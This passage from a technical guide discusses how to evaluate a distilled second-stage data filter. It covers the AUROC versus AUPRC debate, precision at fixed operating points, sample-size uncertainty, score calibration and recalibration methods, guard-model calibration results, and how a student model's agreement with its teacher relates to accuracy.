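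The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of screening, because the two tests also covered different organisms. The exception, RNAmicro, went from last place in AUROC to first. Saito and Rehmsmeier built the second test using the method of RNAmicro's developers, which may have favored RNAmicro.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of easy negatives in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They added negatives in two ways to the test set of a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to a target. When they drew the extra negatives at random from the existing ones, AUROC stayed the same and AUPRC changed a great deal. When they added only copies of the lowest-scoring negative, AUROC rose toward 1 and AUPRC did not change. Testing a second-stage filter on random documents resembles the second procedure, because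 any student would score most of the acceptable documents near zero.

The test documents, like the training documents, should therefore come from what the first stage hands on.

### Precision-recall curves

The usual way to calculate AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is *average precision*, which is the mean of the precision values recorded each time the cut-off reaches another positive. For the nine documents, the four values are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/7, and their mean is 0.83. With ten copies of each acceptable document, the values are 1, 1, 3/13 and 4/34, and their mean is 0.59. AUROC is 0.80 in both cases.

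Random scores have an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced test but far better than chance when 1% of the documents are positive. HarmAug's AUPRC figures allow a fair comparison between models, because every model was tested on the same benchmarks, but not between benchmarks.

AUPRC also depends on how it is calculated. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses average precision because joining the points of the curve with straight lines overestimates the area. Suppose one cut-off catches 100 positives with no false alarms, and the next catches 200 with 200 false alarms. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5, so a straight line would put it at 0.75 halfway between. But at that point the filter would have caught 150 positives with 100 false alarms, a precision of 0.60. *Local data augmentation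 for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead uses the best precision available at a given recall or higher, which can raise the curve but never lower it.

### The dispute over rare positives

Many papers state that AUPRC is the better measure when positives are rare, and Saito and Rehmsmeier's paper is one of the main sources for this claim. In their simulations, one classifier had 50% recall at a 16% false positive rate. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, its precision was about 75%. With 10,000 negatives, its precision fell to about 25%, but the ROC curve looked the same. They argue that a reader who sees only the ROC curve will probably overestimate the classifier.

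They also simulated two classifiers that both have an AUROC of 0.8 but differ at the top of the ranking. The classifiers' score distributions imply that, at a 1% false positive rate, the first finds 32% of the positives and the second finds 4%. Their AUPRCs differ clearly. But the second is better at high recall. To find 90% of the positives, it flags 44% of the negatives, while the first flags 66%.

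Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve stays the same when prevalence changes because the classifier has not changed. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from the curve, so no information is missing. They see AUPRC's dependence on prevalence as the real drawback, because it mixes the quality of the classifier with the composition of the test set. In their simulations, subtracting the prevalence from AUPRC or dividing by it did not remove this dependence.

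For the two classifiers with equal AUROC, they recommend a *partial AUROC*, the area under only the left part of the ROC curve, here up to a false positive rate of 10%. Dividing that area by 0.1 gives the average recall over the range, which is 45% for the classifier that is better at the top of the ranking and 18% for the other.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived the exact relationship between the two areas. Let *t* be the score of a random positive, *F*(*t*) the false positive rate with the cut-off at *t*, and *q*(*t*) the share of all documents flagged there. Then

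AUROC = 1 − average of *F*(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of *F*(*t*)/*q*(*t*).

Dividing by *q*(*t*) makes false alarms near the top of the ranking count for more, because few documents have been flagged at that point. The nine documents illustrate this with two places where an acceptable document ranks directly above a positive, one near the top (0.80 and 0.70) and one lower down (0.40 and 0.30).

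| | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Upper pair swapped | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Lower pair swapped | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Correcting either mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but correcting the upper one raises AUPRC more. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on which mistakes do more harm, and not only on how rare positives are. They recommend AUROC when misses are worse, because the cut-off will then be low and mistakes lower in the ranking will matter most. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are worse, as in choosing a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

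They also warn that AUPRC can favor groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation, they combined two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose whichever small random reshuffling of the scores most improved the overall AUPRC. The ranking improved in the 5% group and got worse in the 1% group. On four real datasets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, and the bias toward the higher-prevalence group grew with the difference in prevalence. If a filter covers several kinds of unwanted material, a team that picks its student by overall AUPRC may get one that is good at detecting the common kinds and poor at detecting the rare ones.

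They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better for rare classes. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

Van Calster and colleagues defend AUROC, writing, "There are no grounds to call AUROC misleading". They object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and leaves out true negatives, which matter in medicine because each one is a patient spared an unnecessary treatment. In a filter, the true negatives are the acceptable documents that stay in the collection, so a team that wants to keep good data has reason to count them too.

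Researchers still disagree about how to evaluate classifiers on imbalanced data. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), on methods that predict missing connections in networks, found that AUROC and AUPRC ranked the methods quite differently when negatives outnumbered positives ten to one, and recommends AUPRC on a realistically imbalanced test. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) argues, from three datasets with 0.17% to 2.9% positives, that AUROC can mask important differences when the two kinds of error have different costs. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, consider AUROC insufficient for imbalanced clinical data and recommend adding measures such as F1 averaged over the classes. But Van Calster and colleagues found that F1 was the only one of 32 measures to meet neither of their two main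 criteria. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the general preference for AUPRC, which Ratigan and colleagues consider refuted.

McDermott and colleagues make the stronger case on the general claim, since they prove their result and the later papers don't overturn it. Saito and Rehmsmeier are also right that, in practice, people misread ROC curves when positives are rare. But AUROC and AUPRC both average over cut-offs that a given filter will never use. Once a team knows roughly which cut-off it will use, it can measure performance there directly.

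### Measuring where the filter will operate

One such measure is recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as the 50% recall at 1% in the bell-curve example. The fixed rate has to suit the prevalence. At 1% prevalence, a false positive rate of 10% limits precision to 9% even if the filter catches everything. It is easy to set the rate too high, as Richardson and colleagues do in their own example. They imagine a researcher who can afford to test 100 of 100,000 antibodies, and suggest the partial AUROC up to a 10% false positive rate. But choosing 100 antibodies gives a false positive rate of about 0.1% at most, so nearly all of that partial area describes selections of far more antibodies than the researcher can afford to test.

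Van Calster and colleagues raise a related objection to partial areas, which is that the tolerable false positive rate depends on prevalence and recall. One way to avoid this problem is to set a minimum precision instead. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* measures the highest recall possible while keeping the share of false alarms among the flags under a cap. Jaspers and colleagues instead fix recall at 90% and report precision, which suits a task where missing a case is the worse error.

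Ratigan and colleagues add a limit on the total number of flags, because hospital staff can respond to only so many alarms. They reanalyzed three warning scores for patients at risk of deteriorating, using published ROC curves from 362,926 hospital stays. The curves cross, and each score was best under some combination of limits, although the original study had concluded that NEWS outperformed the other two. NEWS was best when staff could respond to alarms for more than 5% of cases, while its successor, NEWS2, was best when they could respond to few alarms and needed high precision. For a student that escalates documents to a large model, the equivalent limit is the number of calls the team can pay for.

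### How many positives the test needs

All these measures are estimates from a sample, and their reliability depends heavily on how many positives it contains. Suppose a team gold-labels 2,000 random documents from the million, of which about 20 will be positives. If the student catches 18 of them, the measured recall is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%. A sample of 2,000 from the 50,000 documents handed on would contain about 380 positives, and the interval would be 87% to 93%.

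AUROC is somewhat more stable because it uses the whole ranking. In the bell-curve example, where the true AUROC is 0.95, most samples with 20 positives would give a value between 0.91 and 0.99, and most with 380 would give one between 0.94 and 0.96. With very few positives, even a useless filter can get a fairly good AUROC by chance. If a test has five positives and many negatives, random scores reach 0.75 or more about once in 40 attempts.

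Precision can be even less certain. At 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the student would flag about 10 positives and 20 acceptable documents among the 2,000. That gives a precision of 33%, with an interval from 19% to 51%.

A team can reduce the uncertainty by adding positives to the test set. Recall depends only on the positives and the false positive rate only on the acceptable documents, so the team can measure each separately and then calculate precision using the true prevalence. The added positives have to be typical, because a set collected by searching for obvious cases would make recall look too high. The test also needs plenty of acceptable documents. Three false alarms among 300 acceptable documents give a false positive rate of 1%, but the interval runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. At 50% recall and 1% prevalence, precision could then be anywhere from 15% to 60%.

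Jaspers and colleagues used this approach in the esophagus competition. Their hidden test set had 3,232 abnormal images and 23,176 normal ones. They kept all the normal images, drew about 230 abnormal ones at random to get the ratio of 100 to 1, calculated each measure, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The spread of the results gives an interval for each measure, but it may be too narrow because they resampled single images, and several images of the same patient carry less information than images of different patients. The public training set contained only 158 abnormal images, and one team that split it into five parts found that precision at 90% recall varied too much between parts to be estimated reliably.

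A model can meet a precision requirement on a large validation set and still miss it on the test set. Ratigan and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care, using 19,267 stays for validation and as many for testing, about 11% of which ended in death. Some models that reached the required 50% precision on the validation set fell short on the test set, with a precision of 44% in one case. They attribute this to statistical variation and suggest aiming slightly above the precision needed. Selection probably contributed as well, because the team chose among more than 140 candidate curves by their validation results, and the best of many results tends to be partly due to luck.

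## When can a score be read as a probability?

Precision at a cut-off is an average over everything the filter flags. It doesn't show how likely it is that one particular document with a score of 0.8 should be removed. If the student is calibrated, the answer is 80%. In symbols, a student is calibrated if

P(should be removed | score = *s*) = *s*

for every score *s* that it gives. The probability here is a frequency in some collection of documents, so the same student can be calibrated on one collection and badly off on another.

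### A reliability curve from five bins

Few documents share the same score, so a team checks calibration by grouping documents into score ranges, called bins. Suppose the team gold-labels 1,000 random documents from the 50,000 that the first stage passes on, and finds that 190 of the 1,000 should be removed.

| Scores | Documents | Average score | Should be removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
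| 0 to 0.2 | 700 | 0.05 | 35 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 80 | 0.30 | 16 | 20% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 19 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 50 | 0.70 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 120 | 0.95 | 90 | 75% |

A *reliability curve* is a plot of this table. The horizontal axis shows the average score in each bin, and the vertical axis shows the share of positives (*Probability calibration*, a guide from the programming library scikit-learn). A calibrated student's points lie on the diagonal, and a point below it means that the scores in that bin are too high. This student's curve is on the diagonal at a score of 0.05, but it is 10 percentage points below at 0.30 and 20 below at 0.95.

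*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the documents:

ECE = 0.70 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.043.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, where the truth is 1 for a document that should be removed and 0 for an acceptable one. A document with a score of 0.95 has a squared difference of 0.0025 if it should be removed and 0.9025 if it is acceptable. If every document has its bin's average score, the Brier score for the table is 0.099. Lower is better for both measures.

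ECE alone can make a useless student look perfect. A student that gave every document a score of 0.19 would have an ECE of 0, because 19% of the documents should be removed. The course notes *Calibration, Imbalanced Data* make the same point with a classifier that always answers 50% on balanced data. The constant student's Brier score would be 0.154, much worse than the 0.099 of the student in the table. But the Brier score also depends on how well a student separates the documents that should be removed from the rest. Correcting every score in the table to the true share of its bin would lower the Brier score only from 0.099 to 0.092, and the remaining 0.092 comes from imperfect separation.

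*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) combines the verdicts of many automated judges. It uses the Brier score and the log loss (the cross-entropy from training) as its main measures because neither needs bins.

### The same ranking with different scores

Suppose a second student ranks the same 1,000 documents in the same order, but its scores in the five bins are 0.05, 0.20, 0.38, 0.60 and 0.75. Its ECE is 0. If documents in the same bin count as ties, both students have an AUROC of 0.855. But with a cut-off of 0.8, the first student flags 120 documents and the second flags none. To flag the same 120 documents, the second student needs a lower cut-off, such as 0.7.

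Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a high AUROC is no evidence that 0.8 means 80%.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the calibration error is at least the difference between the average score and the prevalence, which gives a quick check that doesn't need bins. For the first student, the average score is 0.233 and the prevalence is 0.190, so the error is at least 0.043. Here the bound equals the ECE because the average score is higher than the fraction of positives in every bin.

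### What the bins hide

The scores in the top bin are 20 points too high, even though the ECE is only 0.043. A filter with a cut-off of 0.8 flags only documents in that bin. The ECE is low because it is an average over all 1,000 documents, and 700 of them are in the lowest bin, where the scores are accurate and the filter removes nothing.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can be low even when the high scores are far too high, especially when positives are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents should be removed. The student gives 9,900 documents an average score of 0.005, which is about right because 50 of them should be removed. It flags the other 100 with a score of 0.95, but only 50 of these should be removed. The ECE is about 0.005, although half of the flags are wrong.

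Many studies use bins with equal numbers of documents. With ten such bins, the 100 flagged documents would share a bin with 900 low-scoring ones, and the gap of 45 points would appear as 4.5. Bins of equal width keep the flagged documents separate, but there may be too few of them to measure the gap. In a test of 2,000 documents, this student would flag about 20. If 10 of those should be removed, the true share among all flagged documents could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

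Measuring *confidence* instead of the score also loses detail. Confidence is the probability of whichever answer the classifier chose, so a score of 0.30 becomes 70% confidence that the document is acceptable. In the five-bin table, the 80 documents around 0.30 and the 50 around 0.70 would fall into the same bin. The classifier is correct on 80% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 72% of them together. Compared with 70% confidence, the two 10-point errors mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 2 points.

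For a filter, it is more useful to take only the documents above the cut-off, compare their average score with the share that are positive, and state how many there are.

### Why a student's scores are off

Hard labels are one cause of overconfident scores, because a "yes" label pulls the student's score toward 1 even if the teacher was only 60% sure. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation? (2026)* found a related effect in text generation, where ten small students trained on single answers sampled from GPT-2 had noticeably narrower output distributions than GPT-2 itself.

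Long training also makes the scores too extreme. Once a network classifies all its training documents correctly, it can still lower its loss by pushing their scores closer to 0 and 1. It will give similarly extreme scores to new documents, including some it gets wrong.

Enriching the training set with positives, or giving them more weight, also raises the scores. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic (2026)*, a review of methods for unbalanced data, reports that logistic regressions trained on artificially balanced data strongly overestimated the probability of the rare class. Their AUROC was no higher than that of models trained on the original data, and moving the cut-off improved the balance between false positives and false negatives just as much as rebalancing did. The review also reports that, across 1,566 prediction models built on four health databases, rebalancing generally didn't raise AUROC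 and led to overestimated risks.

Even soft labels can carry the teacher's overconfidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of language models acting as judges significantly overstated how often they were right. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) measured overconfidence in both teacher and student on multiple-choice questions. The teacher's average confidence was 74.5%, but it answered only 44.7% correctly. A student trained on its output probabilities had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy. The paper then trained a small classifier on the teacher's internal activations and used the classifier's probabilities as soft labels. A student trained on these had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy, which reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 21 points to 6.

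A student can also be better calibrated than its teacher. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had GPT-5-nano rate texts for qualities such as politeness and state its confidence in each rating. They counted a rating as correct if it was close enough to a human one. They then trained BERT on soft labels that assigned the stated confidence to the chosen rating and spread the remainder over the others. Averaged over nine datasets, ECE fell from 0.403 for GPT-5-nano to 0.228 for BERT, and the Brier score fell from 0.376 to 0.248. Training on many noisy confidences probably averaged out some of the noise. An ECE of 0.228 is still far too high to treat the scores as probabilities.

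*Trust the uncertain teacher (2026)* suggests calibrating the teacher before distillation and reports that students of calibrated teachers had lower calibration error when the data changed.

### Calibrated to the verdicts or to the truth

A student trained on verdicts can at best learn how often the teacher would answer "yes". Its scores may match the verdicts perfectly and still be wrong about the documents. Suppose that the teacher would flag 90% of the documents with a score of 0.9. Suppose also that 80% of those flags would be right, and that 10% of the documents it would pass should be removed. The share that should really be removed is then

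0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

This bin would lie exactly on the diagonal if the reliability curve were drawn with the teacher's verdicts, but 17 points below it if the curve were drawn with gold labels.

The difference can be much larger when positives are rare. If 1% of documents are positive, a teacher that flags 90% of the positives and 3% of the acceptable documents flags 0.9% + 2.97% = 3.87% of all documents. A student perfectly calibrated to the teacher's verdicts then has an average score of 0.0387, nearly four times the true prevalence.

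*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations (2025)* corrects this bias in overall averages. It uses items that both people and the judge have labeled to estimate the shares of positives (*q*₁) and negatives (*q*₀) that the judge labels correctly. If the judge flags a share *v* of all items, solving the sum above for the prevalence gives (*v* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1). In the example, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87 = 1%.

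That corrects the average but not the individual scores, because the teacher's errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Recalibrating the scores to the truth requires gold labels for documents across the range of scores. More judgments from the teacher would only make the student's scores match the teacher's judgments more closely.

### Correcting for prevalence

If the only problem is that the training set contained too many positives, a formula can correct the scores without any new labels. Suppose a student trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives is calibrated on such data. Of 100 balanced documents with a score of 0.90, 90 should be removed and 10 are acceptable. In a collection where 1% should be removed, there are 99 acceptable documents for every positive, instead of one. The same 90 positives therefore come with 10 × 99 = 990 acceptable documents, and the probability is

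90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3%.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*) for a probability *p*:

corrected odds = odds of the score × (odds of a positive in use) / (odds of a positive in training).

A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9. Multiplying by 1/99 gives odds of 0.091, or a probability of 8.3%. This reverses the earlier formula for weighted positives, with a weight of 99.

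| Score of a student trained on balanced data | Probability at 19% prevalence | Probability at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 68% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 50% |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 91% |

At 1% prevalence, every document that is more likely than not to be positive has a score between 0.99 and 1. Rounding to two decimals would erase most of the differences among these documents' scores.

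The correction assumes that only the proportions of positives and acceptable documents differ between training and use, and that the documents within each class look the same. This assumption fails when a student trained on random documents is used only on those passed on by a first stage, because the acceptable documents among them are harder to classify. It also fails when the training positives were found by searching for telltale words, because those positives are unusually obvious.

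*The Hidden Cost of Resampling (2026)* tested the correction on two kinds of classifier built from decision trees. It repaired the scores when the data had been balanced by discarding negatives at random, which changes only the proportion of positives to negatives. It failed with SMOTE, which creates new positives by interpolating between real ones and so changes what the positives look like.

Afrin and Shihab also tried a version that estimates the new prevalence from unlabeled scores. This version helped in simulations where only the prevalence changed, but it made the average Brier score slightly worse when they moved a judge between real tasks, such as from mathematics to summarization.

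### Recalibration with gold labels

When the cause of the error is unclear, a team can use gold-labeled documents to fit a correction to the scores. These documents must not come from the student's training set, and testing the corrected scores requires a third set. The usual methods adjust the student's raw output, the log-odds *z* = log(*s* / (1 − *s*)), then convert the result back into a probability with σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

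*Temperature scaling* replaces the score with σ(*z*/*T*). A temperature *T* above 1 moves every score toward 0.5, and one below 1 moves scores away from it. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. For the student in the five-bin table, this would improve the scores in the top bin, where the true share is 75%, but it would also raise 0.05, which was correct, to 0.19. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature, so temperature scaling can't undo a change in prevalence.

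*Platt scaling* adds an intercept and replaces the score with σ(*az* + *b*). With *a* = 0.7 and *b* = −0.75, a student score of 0.95 becomes 0.79 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.06. The prevalence correction is the special case with *a* = 1. For a student trained on balanced data and used at 1% prevalence, *b* = −log 99. *Beta calibration*, which Li uses, has a third parameter, so it can correct high and low scores differently.

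*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases. If five documents, ordered from lowest to highest score, have true labels 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, the third and fourth labels are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the new scores are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The step function can follow any rising curve, but it can also fit the noise in a small sample.

| Method | What it fits | Labels needed | Effect on the ranking |
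|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence correction | Nothing | None, if both prevalences are known | None |
| Temperature scaling | One number | Few | None |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | More than temperature scaling | None if *a* is above 0 |
| Isotonic regression | A staircase | About 1,000 or more | Creates ties |

The scikit-learn documentation (in a copy on GitVerse) advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 documents, and suggests Platt scaling for very unbalanced data because it has an intercept. The 1,000 figure can mislead for a filter, because at 1% prevalence 1,000 random documents contain only about ten positives, which is very little evidence for the upper end of the isotonic step function. A team can label more high-scoring documents than a random sample would contain, but it must then weight them by how often they occur.

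A few labels from the new task can help more than a correction fitted on another task. Afrin and Shihab had eight small language models rate the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks with 40 answers each. They fitted each correction on one task and applied it to another, in all 448 combinations. Platt scaling fitted this way made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases, and temperature scaling in 13%. With 16 labels from the new task, those figures fell to 12% for Platt scaling and 9% for temperature scaling. In a fifth of the Platt fits from another task, *a* was close to 0, which gave nearly every answer the same probability and erased much of the ranking. Afrin and Shihab attribute these failures to small samples from tasks where the share of correct answers was extremely high or low. A filter has the same problem when positives are rare, since 16 random labels could easily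 include none.

Recalibration can't add information that the scores lack. In their social-science study, Wang and colleagues recalibrated the confidences of eight language models with 1,000 labeled texts per dataset. For GPT-5-mini, Platt scaling lowered ECE from 0.533 to 0.031 and the Brier score from 0.485 to 0.157. Temperature scaling lowered the Brier score only to 0.249, almost exactly the 0.25 that a model would get by always answering 50%. Platt scaling also left many of the confidences close together, near the average accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe this as a collapse and prefer temperature scaling, but the confidences probably clustered because the original ones contained little information about which ratings were right.

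### Guard models and decision models

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine language models that screen chatbot conversations for harmful material. They used 12 public datasets and calculated confidence from the probabilities of the two answer words, such as "safe" and "unsafe". WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for users' prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for chatbots' responses, at 11.4%. Several of the models made most of their predictions with a confidence between 90% and 100%.

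ECE varies widely around these averages. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. Part of this variation comes from differences in the share of prompts that are harmful. SimpleSafetyTests, for example, contains only harmful prompts, so no guard calibrated for ordinary traffic could also be calibrated on it.

On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Liu and colleagues cite the high ECE as a reason to doubt its reliability. Most of that error can't be overconfidence, because an F1 of 92.8% means that at most about 13% of the answers were wrong, so overconfidence could account for at most about 13 points. The rest would have to come from prompts on which WildGuard was right more often than its confidence suggested.

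Temperature scaling helped only a little. The team fitted the temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others, because many had no data set aside to fit it on. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell from 14.4% to 14.0%, but MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The team also tried a method that needs no labels, which measures the guard's answer to an empty input and divides that bias out of its other answers. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for most guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.

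*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, October 2026) compares small trained classifiers with *decision models*, which read a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Rafe and Das gave the same questions to eight decision models and four ordinary language models. They measured the ECE of the top answer with ten bins of equal size.

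Calibration depended on the task as much as on the model. A commercial decision model called Jev had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.033 on office workflows and 0.032 on sorting requests into 150 categories, but 0.251 on four social-science tasks. The reference answers for the workflows came from another language model, so the low error there shows calibration to that model's verdicts. Fitting a temperature on held-out answers lowered the social-science ECE to 0.038, but this understates the error because it pools tasks where Jev was overconfident with tasks where it was underconfident. On single tasks, the decision models had an ECE between 0.031 and 0.105 after scaling.

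A correction can also make calibration worse outside the setting it was fitted for. Kev-9B, an open decision model, has a built-in temperature of 2.30. This lowered its ECE from 0.295 to 0.138 on the social-science tasks, which have two to six options, but raised it from 0.051 to 0.377 with 150 options.

One model in the benchmark was well calibrated but had no skill. It could not fit the text of all 150 options into its input and picked the right one only 0.5% of the time, yet its ECE was 0.031, slightly lower than Jev's. Rafe and Das write that scaling "cannot create resolution".

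Language models' token probabilities, the usual source of soft labels, were poorly calibrated in some cases. On the workflows, Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 0.999 in 78% of the decisions, but its accuracy was 74%. Soft labels from such a teacher would be almost the same as hard ones. Small encoders were sometimes much better calibrated. A DeBERTa model had an ECE of 0.022 on banking queries, where it was right 95% of the time, but 0.110 on emotions in online comments, where it was right 76% of the time. These encoders learned from the benchmarks' own labels, so their results are weak evidence about students that learn from a teacher.

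### Does better calibration improve decisions?

Calibration can have little effect on decisions. *AutoRelAnnotator* (Rokon, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Walmart that rates how well an advertised product fits a search, on a scale from 0 to 4. A 184-million-parameter encoder rates each search-product pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to a model with 2 billion parameters and then, if necessary, to one with 8 billion. The team used half of a set of 100,000 human-rated pairs to fit the calibration and the other half to test the system.

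| Calibration | ECE | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 88.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.040 | 88.5% |
| Platt scaling | 0.027 | 88.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 88.5% |
| Isotonic regression per class | 0.017 | 89.1% |

The best-performing method fits a separate staircase for each of the five ratings. The models were overconfident in ratings of 0 and 4 and underconfident in the ratings between. A single staircase adjusts 0.9 confidence the same way whether the rating is a 4 or a 2, so it barely changes the order in which pairs qualify for escalation. Separate staircases can change that order, which is probably why they gained 0.6 points over the single one despite a slightly higher ECE. The gain is statistically significant, but fitting the staircases took 50,000 rated pairs, and the team refits them every quarter.

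A second-stage filter with one fixed cut-off needs even less from its scores, because it uses only whether each score is above or below the cut-off. Recalibrating the scores and moving the cut-off to match would flag exactly the same documents, so it doesn't matter whether the cut-off is 0.3 or 0.97. The filter does need a stable ranking and a cut-off whose precision and recall the team has measured on gold labels from the documents the filter will receive.

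Scores need to be calibrated probabilities when someone uses them in calculations, such as estimating how much unwanted material remains. In the five-bin table, the scores of the 880 documents below 0.8 add up to 119, but only 100 of those documents should be removed. Calibration is also necessary when someone applies one cut-off to several students or several categories of unwanted material, since a score of 0.8 may otherwise mean something different in each. A cut-off calculated from how serious each kind of error is also assumes that the scores are probabilities.

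Recalibrating the scores without moving the cut-off can make a working system worse. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, the system accepted an answer if its score was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained for a fixed penalty. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Retraining a student can also shift its scores, so the cut-off should be tested again for each new version, even if the AUROC hasn't changed.

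## What does agreement with the teacher prove?

Fidelity, the share of held-out documents on which the student agrees with the teacher, measures only how well the student imitates the teacher. The filter's accuracy also depends on the teacher's mistakes and how many of them the student repeats.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Suppose a team has gold labels for 1,000 of the 50,000 documents that pass the first stage, and compares those labels with the teacher's verdicts and the student's flags.

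| Truth | Teacher's verdict | Student flags | Student passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be removed | yes | 160 | 11 |
| Should be removed | no | 5 | 14 |
| Acceptable | yes | 60 | 21 |
| Acceptable | no | 19 | 710 |

The student agrees with the teacher on 160 + 14 + 60 + 710 = 944 documents, a fidelity of 94.4%. The teacher labels 900 documents correctly and the student labels 896 correctly.

Precision depends heavily on whose labels the student is tested against. The student flags 244 documents. The teacher would also flag 220 of them, so precision measured against the teacher is 90%. But only 165 of the 244 should be removed, so the true precision is 68%. Recall happens to be 87% by either standard.

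When the student and teacher disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Here the student alone is right on 26 documents and the teacher alone on 30, so the student's accuracy is 90.0 + 2.6 − 3.0 = 89.6%. The student's accuracy can't differ from the teacher's by more than the disagreement rate, here 5.6 points. Fidelity therefore gives information about the student's accuracy only if the teacher's accuracy is already known. High fidelity is also easy to achieve when positives are rare. If the teacher flags 1% of documents, a student that flags nothing agrees with it on 99% of them.

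### How a student can beat its teacher

*LLMAAA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy argument for why a student can be right more often than the model that labeled its training data. Suppose the teacher labels each item correctly with probability *p*, independently, and *p* is above 0.5. A student trained on these labels with cross-entropy minimizes its loss by giving the right answer probability *p* every time, and a student that does this is always right at a cut-off of 0.5.

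For example, suppose 100 documents should all be removed and look alike to the student. If the teacher flags a random 80 of them, the student learns a score of about 0.8 for the whole group and flags all 100.

The argument holds only if the teacher is right more than half the time within each such group, not just overall. If the teacher flags only 30 of the 100, the student learns a score of 0.3 and passes them all, so 70 errors become 100. *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) cites a similar result from image classification, where distillation raised average accuracy but amplified errors on difficult classes. The cut-off also matters. If the teacher wrongly flags a random 20% of a group of acceptable documents, a student with a cut-off of 0.1 will flag the entire group.

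In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT labeled 500 texts for each of three datasets, either finding names in a text or identifying how two people are related. BERT students trained on these labels averaged an F1 of 79.2, compared with 75.3 for ChatGPT. That lead depended on which texts ChatGPT labeled. The best students trained on texts that were hard for an earlier version of the student, while students trained on 500 random texts only matched ChatGPT.

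The team also had 100 gold-labeled texts, which it used in ChatGPT's prompts and to give unreliable labels less weight in training. On the Chinese dataset, ChatGPT scored 70.7, its student 74.0, and a BERT trained only on those 100 texts 73.0. Most of the student's lead over ChatGPT could therefore have come from the gold labels, although the paper reports that students can beat the teacher even without the weighting. On the same dataset, the student's lead was smaller when the teacher was better. GPT-3 scored 29.5 and its student 56.6, while GPT-4 scored 73.7 and its student 74.9.

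*Multistage Collaborative Knowledge Distillation from a Large Language Model* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect when GPT-3.5 Turbo labeled the grammatical structure of sentences or the parts of a user's request. A 220-million-parameter student beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on all four datasets, by 1.4 to 4.9 points of F1. The student reproduced its training labels almost perfectly, including the bad ones, but on new sentences it mostly followed the pattern in the good labels, because the bad ones had no consistent pattern to learn.

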